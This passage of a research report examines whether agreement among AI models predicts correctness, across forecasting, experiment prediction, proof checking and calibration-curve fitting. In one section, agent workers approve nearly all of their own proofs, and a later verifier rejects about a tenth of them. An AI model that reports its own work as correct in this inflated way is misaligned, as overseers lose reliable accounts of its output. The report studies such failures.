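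Someone also has to decide how each question turned out. Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. Human resolution is slow and expensive, so some researchers use AI instead. FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters, checked 100 resolutions by its automated resolver and found 4 errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 10%.

Random errors by the AI resolver make a good panel look worse, just as mistakes in a benchmark's answer key do. Errors that the panel and the resolver share make the panel look better. If both rely on the same mistaken news report, the resolver will mark a wrong forecast as right, and it will appear on the curve as a success. The question hasn't really resolved then, because its answer rests on the opinion of models much like those in the panel. People should check a random sample of the AI's resolutions,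 including some on which the panel was unanimous, because checking only the surprising outcomes would miss the shared mistakes.

### Does close agreement mean a smaller error?

For the proposal, the accuracy of combined forecasts matters less than whether their spread indicates how reliable they are. For example, five models that give 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82% have the same mean as five that give 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, but the first mean may be more reliable.

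Algebra gives part of the answer. Let m be the mean of the forecasts, v their variance, and y the outcome, 0 or 1. On any question,

average Brier score of the members = (m − y)² + v.

The first term on the right is the Brier score of the mean forecast, so averaging improves on the typical member's score by exactly the variance. In the World Cup study the improvement was 0.0047, summed over three outcomes, so the models typically differed from their mean by only about four percentage points. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.943. On Douven's full set of questions, the members' average score was 0.342 and their mean forecast scored 0.266, so the typical distance from the mean was about 28 points.

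The World Cup panel agreed closely and matched the bookmakers, while Douven's panel disagreed widely and did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. But the two studies used different models and questions, and only one allowed search, so comparing them doesn't establish whether closer agreement means smaller errors. The algebra doesn't establish this either, because it holds whether the models agree most on the questions with the smallest errors or the largest. Douven cites an analysis by Reia and Fontanari (2021) in which the collective estimate tended to have a larger error when forecasters' estimates were more spread out. That supports using agreement as a sign of reliability, though results from human forecasters with different information may not apply to models trained on similar text.

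The Polymarket results are a reason to be cautious about trusting agreement among models. Li and colleagues measured how closely the models' squared errors rose and fell together from question to question. The average correlation was 0.42 on the older questions and 0.62 on the newer ones. Among the four Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. Li and colleagues think the models all hedged their forecasts in the same way on events they had no information about.

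An extreme case shows how hedging would do this. Suppose that about 30% of questions of a certain type resolve "yes", and every model answers 30% each time because it has no other information. Each model then has a squared error of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Their errors are perfectly correlated and their forecasts agree exactly, but the agreement contains no information about any particular event. The real Claude models had a little more information than this, since they scored 0.183 to 0.192 on the newer questions, while a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216.

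Agreement can also seem to predict accuracy when both depend on how close the forecasts are to 0% or 100%. Five models that all give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads agree perfectly, but their Brier score will be 0.25 whichever way it lands. Forecasts near 0% or 100% have little room to differ, and if they are calibrated, they also have small errors. A study that pools all its questions could therefore find that close agreement goes with small errors because some events are easier to predict. In the World Cup study, the average score improved from 0.620 for the models' least confident forecasts to 0.423 for their most confident, but this may similarly be because models are more confident when a strong team plays a weak one, and those matches are easier to predict.

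A fair test would take questions with nearly the same combined forecast, such as all those on which the panel's mean is close to 80%, and divide them into a group with a narrow spread and a group with a wide one. If the events happen 85% of the time in the first group and 75% in the second, the spread contains information that the mean does not, and the calibration curve should use both. If the events happen 80% of the time in both groups, close agreement adds no information. Neither Douven nor Li and colleagues divided their questions this way.

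A study needs about 250 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference around 80%. Douven's 94 clean questions and the 99 on which Metaculus compared bots with professionals in the spring are too few. ForecastBench is large enough to be promising. Dominus used 423,396 of its published forecasts on resolved market questions, and its organisers run some models without showing them the market price. Those runs could be used to test whether agreement helps when the models have no crowd forecast to copy.

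## Delayed experiments: predicting scientific results before they are known

Few prediction markets cover experiments that nobody has run, so a panel of models usually has no crowd forecast to copy. The answers also depend less on news. Whether a solvent kills liver cells depends on chemistry and biology that stay the same between the prediction and the experiment, whereas a scandal in the last week can overturn an election forecast. Researchers can also choose which experiments to ask about, while forecasters are limited to events that happen anyway. To calibrate a panel for the solvent claim, researchers could test related solvents on liver cells, starting with close relatives of well-studied ones and moving on to less familiar ones to make the questions harder.

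### Choosing between two results

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the real abstract. The researchers calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than asking the model in words.

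Fifteen models, all early ones such as Llama 2 and Galactica, averaged 81.4% accuracy. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% counting only answers from those who rated their expertise on the topic highly.

To check for leakage, Luo and colleagues looked for texts that are hard to compress but unsurprising to a model, a sign of memorization. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign and the BrainBench abstracts didn't. But neither did scientific articles that were definitely in a model's training data, so the check can miss text that a model has read only once. Better evidence against leakage is that a small model also beat the experts after the researchers trained it from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts.

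A model may still score high without reasoning about the brain. Scientists write an abstract's background after they know the result, so its framing can hint at the result. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, so models can learn the necessary patterns without reading as people do.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers, with at least one idea in each pair published after the model's training data ended, and blocked the system from retrieving later papers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of the pairs after further training on 6,000 earlier pairs. Without that training it was right on about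 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing.

However, Wen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted the model as correct only if it chose the right idea both times. Independent random guesses would score only 25% under this rule. A model that chose the same idea in both orders for 65% of the pairs, and was right on 80% of those, would score 52%, so the untrained models may have had some knowledge. Their accuracy on the consistent answers alone would show whether they did, but the paper doesn't report it.

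They also compared the trained system with 25 language-processing researchers on 45 pairs. Five researchers voted on each pair. Their majority was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29, but with so few pairs, the difference could be luck. Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, not far above the 69% expected if all five had voted by tossing coins.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since studied the same task using many pairs from public leaderboards.

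### Estimating an effect

Predicting the size of an effect is harder than choosing between two results. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play representative Americans in 70 survey experiments. They predicted each effect by comparing the simulated answers of the treated and untreated groups. The 476 predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects.

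The final version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and reports accuracy similar to pooled human forecasts. The correlation between predicted and actual effects stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once, but was comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. The main analysis used only GPT-4 to simulate the respondents, so the result applies to one model rather than a panel.

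The predicted effects were also systematically too large, which a correlation doesn't reveal. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) warns of the same exaggeration and tries specializing a model for each trial, using data from related trials and a small pilot sample.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models directly for the size of the effect. The questions came from preregistrations, the public plans researchers file for a study, so the models did not see descriptions written with the results in mind. Six models forecast 862 effects from 21 papers whose results first appeared in May 2026 or later. With effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome, the models' mean squared errors ranged from 0.021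 for GPT-6 Astra to 0.030 for GPT-5.1. Always predicting no effect gave an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect from the other papers gave 0.035. Vivalt collected no human forecasts of the same effects.

The leakage checks were unusually thorough. The models had no web access, and Vivalt excluded papers whose results had come out early in seminar abstracts, slides or press interviews. Vivalt also asked the models to flag any result they recalled. The models flagged none in the final sample but some in the excluded papers, so asking can catch at least some leaks. When Vivalt removed up to about half of the sample, starting with the best-predicted papers, every model still beat the average from the remaining papers.

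Results in the natural sciences are less encouraging. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Fifteen models without web search scored between 14% and 26%, and experts answering questions in their own subfields scored about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which made up 40% of the set, would alone have given an overall score of 10% to 13%. The models were generally most accurate on multiple-choice questions and least accurate on questions that required a number. Background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about three points, while background they wrote themselves usually lowered it.

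### Confidence and agreement

Whether a model's confidence tracked its accuracy depended on the study. On BrainBench, all 15 models were more accurate when the gap in perplexity between the two versions was larger. In Vivalt's study, each model gave ranges meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1 contained it 65% of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the effect was to predict.

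In SciPredict, by contrast, models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever the rating. Luo and colleagues suggest that answers in words may be less reliable than probabilities taken from inside a model, which would help explain the difference from BrainBench. But Vivalt's models also gave their ranges in words, so this can't be the whole explanation. Those models were mostly newer, and part of the width of a good range comes from sampling error, which a model can estimate from the planned number of participants.

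The human experts in SciPredict judged predictability much better than the models did. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy also rose with the experts' ratings, but not with the models' own. A calibration curve for experiments could therefore use expert ratings to separate predictable questions from unpredictable ones before anyone knows the answers.

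Luo, Wen, Sehwag and Vivalt, with their respective colleagues, each had several models answer the same questions, but none showed how accuracy changed with the level of agreement. Luo and colleagues came closest by measuring, for each pair of abstracts, the margin by which a model favoured the real one. Across pairs of models, these margins had an average rank correlation of 0.75, so abstracts that were difficult for one model tended to be difficult for another. The correlation in difficulty between models and human experts was only 0.15.

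As a rough calculation, suppose two models are each right 81.4% of the time and their margins follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.75. They would agree on about 85% of the abstracts and be right on about 87% of those. If their errors were independent, they would be right on 95% of the abstracts they agreed on. With the correlation, the second model's agreement would add about five points of confidence instead of nearly fourteen.

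Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used logistic regression to combine the choices of up to three Llama 2 models and a human expert on 100 BrainBench questions that GPT-4 had written. Adding the expert improved every team, even though the experts were less accurate than the models. When the researchers ignored confidence and used only the choices, the teams did worse, and adding the expert no longer reliably helped. An agreement level also ignores confidence, so it probably discards information that a calibration curve could use.

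Anyone could use Vivalt's data to run the missing test of whether errors were smaller where the models' forecasts were close together. All six models forecast the same 862 effects, and the replication package includes their responses. Vivalt tried different prompts and repeated identical requests, but did not combine the forecasts. The repeated forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97, but this measures only how consistent each model was with itself.

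### What published experiments leave out

Journals prefer results that confirm the hypothesis. Suppose researchers run 100 experiments, 50 of which confirm the hypothesis, and journals publish 40 of those 50 but only 10 of the others. A panel whose members always predict that the hypothesis is right will be unanimous every time. It will be right on 80% of the published experiments but only 50% of all 100. A curve fitted to the published experiments would give unanimous predictions an 80% chance of being right.

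Preregistration reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The plans in Vivalt's study yielded 14,103 questions, but only 1,459, about 10%, made the main sample. Most dropped out because the papers contained no clearly matching result. Papers with longer plans also tended to be easier to predict, and Vivalt had deliberately looked for detailed plans.

Wen and colleagues ran one small test on 33 unpublished comparisons from an earlier project. Researchers on that project had spent about 103 hours implementing each idea and had posted nothing online. Wen and colleagues' system was right on 21 of the comparisons, or 63.6%, compared with 77% on published pairs. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. The unpublished ideas all concerned prompting methods, so the drop may reflect the topic as well as the absence of a publication filter.

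The system may also have relied partly on superficial features. Wen and colleagues tested 289 of these, such as whether an idea was more specialized than its rival. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature favoured the winner and 68.5% on the rest. If several models learned the same preferences from the same papers, they would tend to make the same mistakes on pairs where the feature didn't favour the winner.

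An experiment can also fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. In October 2026 the company Molecule.one used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own software to plan 384 experiments on a new chemical reaction. According to InternetUA's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (2026), the first experiments gave poor results because most of them combined two starting materials that were incompatible, a problem neither the chemists nor the AI had identified. One experiment without the problem material succeeded, and after the team replaced that material and changed the conditions, the reaction worked in 37 of 96 attempts. A predicted success rate of at least one third would have looked wrong after the first round and right after the second. In medicine, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether phase 3 cancer trials will be completed, which can depend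 on recruitment and funding as well as on the drug.

### A test with sealed predictions

A prospective test would start with laboratories that agree to report every result. The organisers would include all the experiments these laboratories are about to begin, or a random sample, so that neither authors nor journals could select the outcomes. Each question would need a fixed scoring rule, such as whether a given dose of a solvent kills at least 10% more liver cells than the untreated control. The question should also specify which run counts. For example, a prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) about the result of a proposed AI training experiment specifies a single run and excludes the best case or an average over several.

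The organisers would then deposit the panel's answers in a time-stamped registry before data collection begins. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers an adaptable template that records which models are eligible, the prompts, and the rules for reading answers and discarding invalid ones. Fixing these in advance prevents anyone from trying several panels and reporting the one that did best.

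The laboratories should not see the predictions until they have finished their experiments. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists might abandon studies when a model's prediction contradicts their own. If that happened here, the calibration set would lose many of the experiments that could have proved a unanimous panel wrong.

Each experiment should include a check that it worked, such as a sample of cells treated with a known poison. If those cells survive, the result doesn't count. Someone who has not seen the predictions should decide whether the result counts, because a person who had seen them would be tempted to blame the laboratory whenever the panel was wrong.

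The analysis would compare the share of correct answers at each agreement level. If unanimous answers are right 90% of the time and split answers 70%, about 62 experiments in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking several questions about one experiment can't replace having several experiments. Vivalt's 862 effects came from only 21 papers, and a few papers accounted for much of the error.

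The organisers should also compare the panel with a simple rule that always predicts the result the researchers hope for. If the panel is unanimous mainly when its prediction matches the rule's, its agreement may add little information.

Finally, experts should rate each experiment's predictability in advance, as they did in SciPredict, so that the organisers can compare agreement levels among experiments with the same rating. Otherwise, unanimous answers could look reliable just because models agree more often on easy questions. For the solvent claim, the most relevant comparison would be among experiments that experts thought nobody could predict.

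## Hard problems that were later settled: proofs and research calculations

Mathematics and theoretical physics supply questions that are near the limit of what experts can do but still have firm answers. Laboratory results are noisy, but a correct proof stays correct, and anyone with the skill can repeat a calculation. The main tests in these fields measured how many problems an AI system solves, not how far to trust several systems when they agree.

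### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof (2026), a testing project run by mathematicians, collects research problems that their authors have solved without making the solutions public. In October 2026 it gave its third batch of ten problems to five AI systems, each with 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymized solutions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Submitting nothing scored zero. If a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

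First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models that each system used.

| System | Models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1), GPT-6 Astra and its Pro version | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege withheld five answers and was right on three of the five it submitted. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, and Astra's cost $36.

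With ten problems, the gap between ProofCouncil's nine and Astra's seven could easily be luck. The two systems had different results on at most four problems, whichever one ProofCouncil missed. If they were equally good, those problems would split at least this unevenly half the time or more.

### How ProofCouncil combines its models

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of its system that entered First Proof's second batch in June. An author agent wrote a proof, and a critic agent looked for gaps and sent it back for revision, with GPT-5.5 Pro in both roles. Every three rounds, the system replaced the critic with one that had not seen the earlier drafts. The author agent could also request a computation or put questions to a council of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of GPT-5.5 Pro, which answered without seeing one another's replies.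 The system accepted a proof once the author agent called it ready and a fresh critic approved it.

The council gave advice that the author could ignore, but it never voted on a finished proof. Copies of the author's own model made the final decision. Acceptance by ProofCouncil is therefore closer to self-consistency than to a panel's consensus. The other models mainly contributed ideas, such as a correct direction that Claude Opus suggested on a problem in discrete probability.

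Several things besides agreement could explain the two extra solutions in October. ProofCouncil spent 52 times as much as Astra alone, could revise its proofs after criticism, and included GPT-6 Astra Pro, which the solo run did not use. Mixing models from different companies also may not have been necessary. Ansatz, the system described in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, used GPT-6 Astra for all its workers and verifiers and also solved nine of the ten problems, one of them after its developers lifted a time limit. But a language model graded Ansatz by comparing its conclusions with the published answers, which is a lower standard than expert review of the proofs. Building a larger system around a model doesn't always help, since MerLean, which also used Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra alone.

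A fairer test would run Astra alone on a $1,888 budget, and also run ProofCouncil with copies of Astra in place of the other models. Comparing both runs with the original would show how much the extra computing and the variety of models each contributed.

### Wrong proofs that several models accepted

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports expert referees' verdicts on 39 solutions from four systems, and it documents cases in which models accepted a wrong proof together. On Problem 8, about matroids, ProofCouncil's author and critic both accepted a proof that the referees rejected. The proof relied on a "fact" that does not appear in the works it cited. When Schmitt and colleagues later showed the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recognized how serious the gap was only after seeing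 the human solution.

On Problem 10, the critic that had followed the earlier drafts accepted the proof in seven rounds, but a fresh critic rejected it each time, and the referees also found it incomplete. The critic made the opposite mistake on Problem 3, rejecting every draft although the referees passed the final one.

Copies of one model can also misread a question in the same way. Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers and received reviews of 21 results. Five were complete solutions, and no reviewer reported a false proof of the stated problem, but two results solved an easier problem than the researcher had intended. ProofCouncil's critic was unlikely to catch this because it read the question the same way as the proof's author.

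Two systems made the same mistake on Problem 3, which concerns a certain weighted sum of random zeros and ones with average p. The problem asks for which probabilities p the sum reaches that average at least a fraction p of the time. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, and GPT-5.5 Pro on its own both based their proofs on the same two unsupported claims and cited works that don't contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the claims as the Los Angeles system had stated it. The two systems ran separately but shared a base model. ProofCouncil also used that model but avoided the mistake, so systems with the same base model don't always make the same errors.

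Four of the second-batch problems had a yes-or-no answer, so we can compare agreement on the answer with the quality of the proofs. A proof passed if the referees found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

| Problem | Systems that argued for the right answer | Proofs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (computability) | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| 5 (random differential equations) | 4 of 4 | 1 |
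| 7 (topology) | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| 8 (matroids) | 3 of 4 | 0 |

The most common answer was right on all four problems, but six of the 14 submissions that argued for it did not pass, and some of those six admitted gaps. A calibration curve for answers would therefore be a misleading guide to whether the models' arguments were sound. Four problems are also far too few to fit a curve, and three of the four systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro.

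Models from different companies can disagree about whether a proof is correct. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran a proof-writing system on an open problem about error-correcting codes. The system accepted a solution only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it. Gemini approved three of the 12 attempts that reached this stage, while GPT rejected all 12. No expert judged the three disputed attempts, so the result doesn't show which model was right.

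In 10 of the 12 checks, the Claude reviewer returned an error or an unreadable reply, which the system recorded as a rejection. This did not affect the outcome, because GPT had rejected everything. But recording errors as rejections would distort a calibration curve, since two approvals and a crash would be counted the same as two approvals and a reasoned objection.

Approval is even less informative when models review their own work. In a version of Ansatz that let its workers do this, they approved 828 of 831 results (99.6%). A fresh verifier later rechecked 206 of these and rejected 20, or about 10%. The sample was not random and the verifier could also be wrong, but the workers' approval rate did not measure accuracy. *QEDBench* (2026) found that several AI judges also graded university-level proofs too generously.

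### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were hard-to-guess numbers, and grading was automatic. With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, got 27 and 21.

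Astra's score was lower at first because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, and in every case the original solution contained a subtle error. After the physicists corrected their solutions, the graders found that Astra's answers were right.

When a reliable panel disagrees with the key, the key is often wrong, as with the benchmark keys discussed earlier. But checking only the disagreements biases the panel's score, because corrections to the key can then raise it but never lower it. Some of the answers that match the key need rechecking too, because some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems and may have picked up the models' errors. When an answer is in dispute, test organisers could give an expert both solutions without revealing which came from a model.

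A vote among the five agents could not have beaten Astra, because Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved. Agreement could still help someone who didn't know which agent was best, because two agents are unlikely to reach the same long number by chance. All 46 of Opus's correct answers matched Astra's.

Models can reach the same number by making the same mistake. On one problem about black holes, Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM, working without web access, all calculated lengths when the problem required areas. If they arrived at the same number, they would have outvoted the other two agents. Chandra and colleagues scored each agent separately, so their results don't show how accuracy varies with agreement. The problems are public, so anyone could measure this by running several models on them and counting the matches.

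### Proof software as a check

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks proofs more reliably than any number of reviewers. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program verifies that each step follows from the rules. Suppose three AI reviewers check the same 100 wrong proofs, and each misses 20% of them. If their errors are independent, fewer than one wrong proof gets past all three on average, but if they all miss the same proofs, 20 do. Lean rejects all 100, however persuasive they are.

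OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 included work with and without this check. An unreleased model produced the 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% came with complete Lean proofs, and the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, later put the share at about 45%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs. Human and model readers can easily miss a sign error, but Lean rejects any step that depends on one.

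Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one people wanted proved. As SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier set of results from OpenAI, a mathematician still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. If ProofCouncil had carried its two misreadings into Lean, Lean would have accepted the proofs of the easier problems. But comparing two statements is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

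When there is no formal proof, a second proof by a different method is better evidence than a second opinion on the first proof. The Komlós conjecture is that vectors of length at most 1 can always be given plus or minus signs so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed constant. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes three main lines of proof that mathematicians and AI systems have recently found, one elementary and another based on an algorithm. A mistake in one would not necessarily affect the others, whereas three reviewers of a single proof could all miss the same gap.

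Researchers could use OpenAI's manuscripts to test how well a panel of models judges proofs, but the manuscripts cover only the 372 problems on which the model succeeded or made progress, out of about 4,000 it tried. A panel that approved every manuscript would have been wrong about only the 17 with known faults, or 2.4%. The test would also need the model's failed attempts on the other 3,600 or so problems, especially attempts that looked convincing.

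### Conjectures settled in 2026

Open conjectures test a different ability, judging whether a statement is true before anyone has proved it. Three important ones in computer science were settled within two days in October 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and researchers had assumed that no method could solve it in time proportional to n raised to a power below 2. They had assumed the same, with a power of 3, about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of both assumptions, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. A day later, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is at least as hard as solving any problem whose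 solutions are quick to check.

The two refuted assumptions are especially useful as test questions because they were the standard view. Models trained on the research literature would probably have agreed that both were true. The same deference to experts would have given the right answer on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Math* reported that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a Lean proof of it. A test set of only conjectures that turned out as expected could not distinguish mathematical judgement from repeating the standard view.

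The refutations also show how much the wording of a question matters. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves only about 1% of the running time, if constant factors are ignored. A panel that had agreed with the formal hypothesis would have been wrong, but it would have been right if it had agreed only that "no method will be much faster". Since both refutations appeared in one paper, they should count as little more than one question in a calibration set.

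Measuring calibration requires probabilities recorded before the answer is known. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang made such a forecast for Problem 8, which they contributed to First Proof's second batch. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and constructing the required map, and a 40–50% chance of verifying the construction correctly. None of the four systems produced a passing proof, and ProofCouncil and GPT-5.5 Pro both failed at the verification. However, one forecast near 50% is almost no evidence of how well calibrated the forecasters are, and this one was about whether AI systems would succeed rather than whether a conjecture was true.

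Neither First Proof nor TheoPhysEval asked a panel of models how likely a statement was to be true, so neither measured how well agreement predicts the truth of an unproved claim. Researchers could still try to measure this with the conjectures settled in October. They would ask several models, without web access and with training data that ended before then, for the probability that each conjecture was true. Open-weight models would be most practical, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using the original version.

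A few famous conjectures would still be a poor sample of open questions. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that an AI agent using Lean attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and resolved 9 (2.5%). It also attempted 492 conjectures about integer sequences and proved 44 (8.9%). AI systems may also guess most accurately on the problems they settle first.

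To build a better calibration set, the organisers would choose unsolved problems and record the panel's answers before work on them begins. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) provides randomly sampled conjectures, and *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has 82 unsolved problems whose solutions should be comparatively easy to check. The organisers would first need to search the literature for existing solutions. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found published solutions that the maintainer of the problem database did not know about.

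## Turning agreement levels into calibrated probabilities

Forecasts, experiments and proofs all leave a record of each model's answer and, later, the right one. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes a raw confidence score from the calibration method that adjusts it. Here the agreement level is the raw score, and the calibration method is fitting a curve to resolved questions.

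### Fixing the panel and counting the votes

The organisers first choose the models and fix everything that could change their answers, including the exact versions, prompts, sampling settings and any access to search. They do this because the calibration curve applies only to the panel it was fitted to. They also decide in advance how to treat unreadable replies, which shouldn't count as disagreement.

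The organisers then need a rule for when two answers are the same. This is easy for yes/no questions. For mathematics, *LLMs as a Jury* compares values rather than text, so 1/2 and 0.5 match. Khanbayov and Kurban counted numbers as agreeing if they were within 5% of the median. Free text is harder. "Damages the liver" and "is toxic to the liver" should match, but "damages the liver at high doses" may not. A rule can split a real consensus if it is too strict or create a false one if it is too loose. The organisers should check a sample of matches by hand and use the same rule for the calibration questions and the target claims.

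With these rules, a program can compute the agreement level for every question. The organisers set some resolved questions aside for testing and fit the curve to the rest.

### A curve from 1,000 questions

Suppose a panel of five models has answered 1,000 yes/no questions whose correct answers are now known. The simplest calibration curve shows the share of the panel's answers that were right at each level of agreement.

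| Agreement level | Questions | Consensus right | Share right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 600 | 552 | 92% | 90–94% |
| 4 of 5 | 250 | 190 | 76% | 70–81% |
| 3 of 5 | 150 | 84 | 56% | 48–64% |

The intervals come from the Wilson score formula. For a share p of n questions, with z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The formula assumes independent questions, so clusters of related ones make the true uncertainty larger.

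The curve also needs to be tested on questions that were not used to fit it. If the organisers fit it to 700 questions and test it on the other 300, about 180 of the 300 will be unanimous. If the true rate is 92%, between 159 and 172 of those 180 answers would usually be right, so the test would detect only large errors in the curve. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The organisers divide the questions into five groups of 200 and predict each group from a curve fitted to the other 800, so every question is used once for testing.

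The Brier score measures how much the curve helps. Giving every answer a probability of 82.6%, the panel's overall accuracy, scores 0.144. Using the raw agreement levels of 100%, 80% and 60% as probabilities scores 0.131, and the fitted curve scores 0.127. Most of the improvement comes from knowing the agreement level, because this panel's raw levels are already close to how often the answers are correct. These scores use the same questions as the fit, so the curve would probably score slightly worse on new questions.

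### Other ways to fit the curve

Counting works well here because there are only three levels, each with at least 150 questions. Larger panels have more levels, some of which may have only a few questions.

Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers. For the example, the best fit is

ln(odds of being right) = 1.11k − 3.15,

where k is the number of models in the majority. This gives 54%, 78% and 92% for three, four and five votes. The method needs little data, but it forces the log-odds to rise by the same amount with each vote. In the example they actually rise by 0.91 from three votes to four and by 1.29 from four to five, which is why the fitted values differ slightly from the counts.

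Isotonic regression assumes only that more agreement never means less accuracy. If accuracy falls as agreement rises in the data, it merges neighbouring levels. Suppose a small calibration set has 9 right out of 12 at three votes (75%) and 14 out of 20 at four votes (70%). Isotonic regression gives both levels 23 out of 32, or 72%. In the 1,000-question example, the shares already rise with agreement, so it leaves them unchanged. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that isotonic regression improved the calibration of confidence that models stated in words.

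Multilevel models help when the questions cover many subjects. Suppose unanimous answers are correct 92% of the time overall, but toxicology has only ten of them, all correct. Toxicology's own record gives 100%, which is too optimistic, while using the overall rate ignores information about the subject. A multilevel model estimates how much subjects really differ and uses this to decide how far to move each one towards the average. If the average gets the weight of 50 questions, 46 of them correct, the estimate for toxicology is (46 + 10)/(50 + 10), or 93%. A subject with 67 correct out of 100 gets (46 + 67)/(50 + 100), or 75%. It moves a smaller share of the way to the average because it has more data.

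A multilevel model can also give a range for a subject with no resolved questions. With the same weight of 50 questions, that range is about 83% to 98%. The range in the table, 90% to 94%, is narrower because it describes the average over the subjects already tested. The wider range is still reliable only if the new subject differs from the tested subjects no more than they differ from one another.

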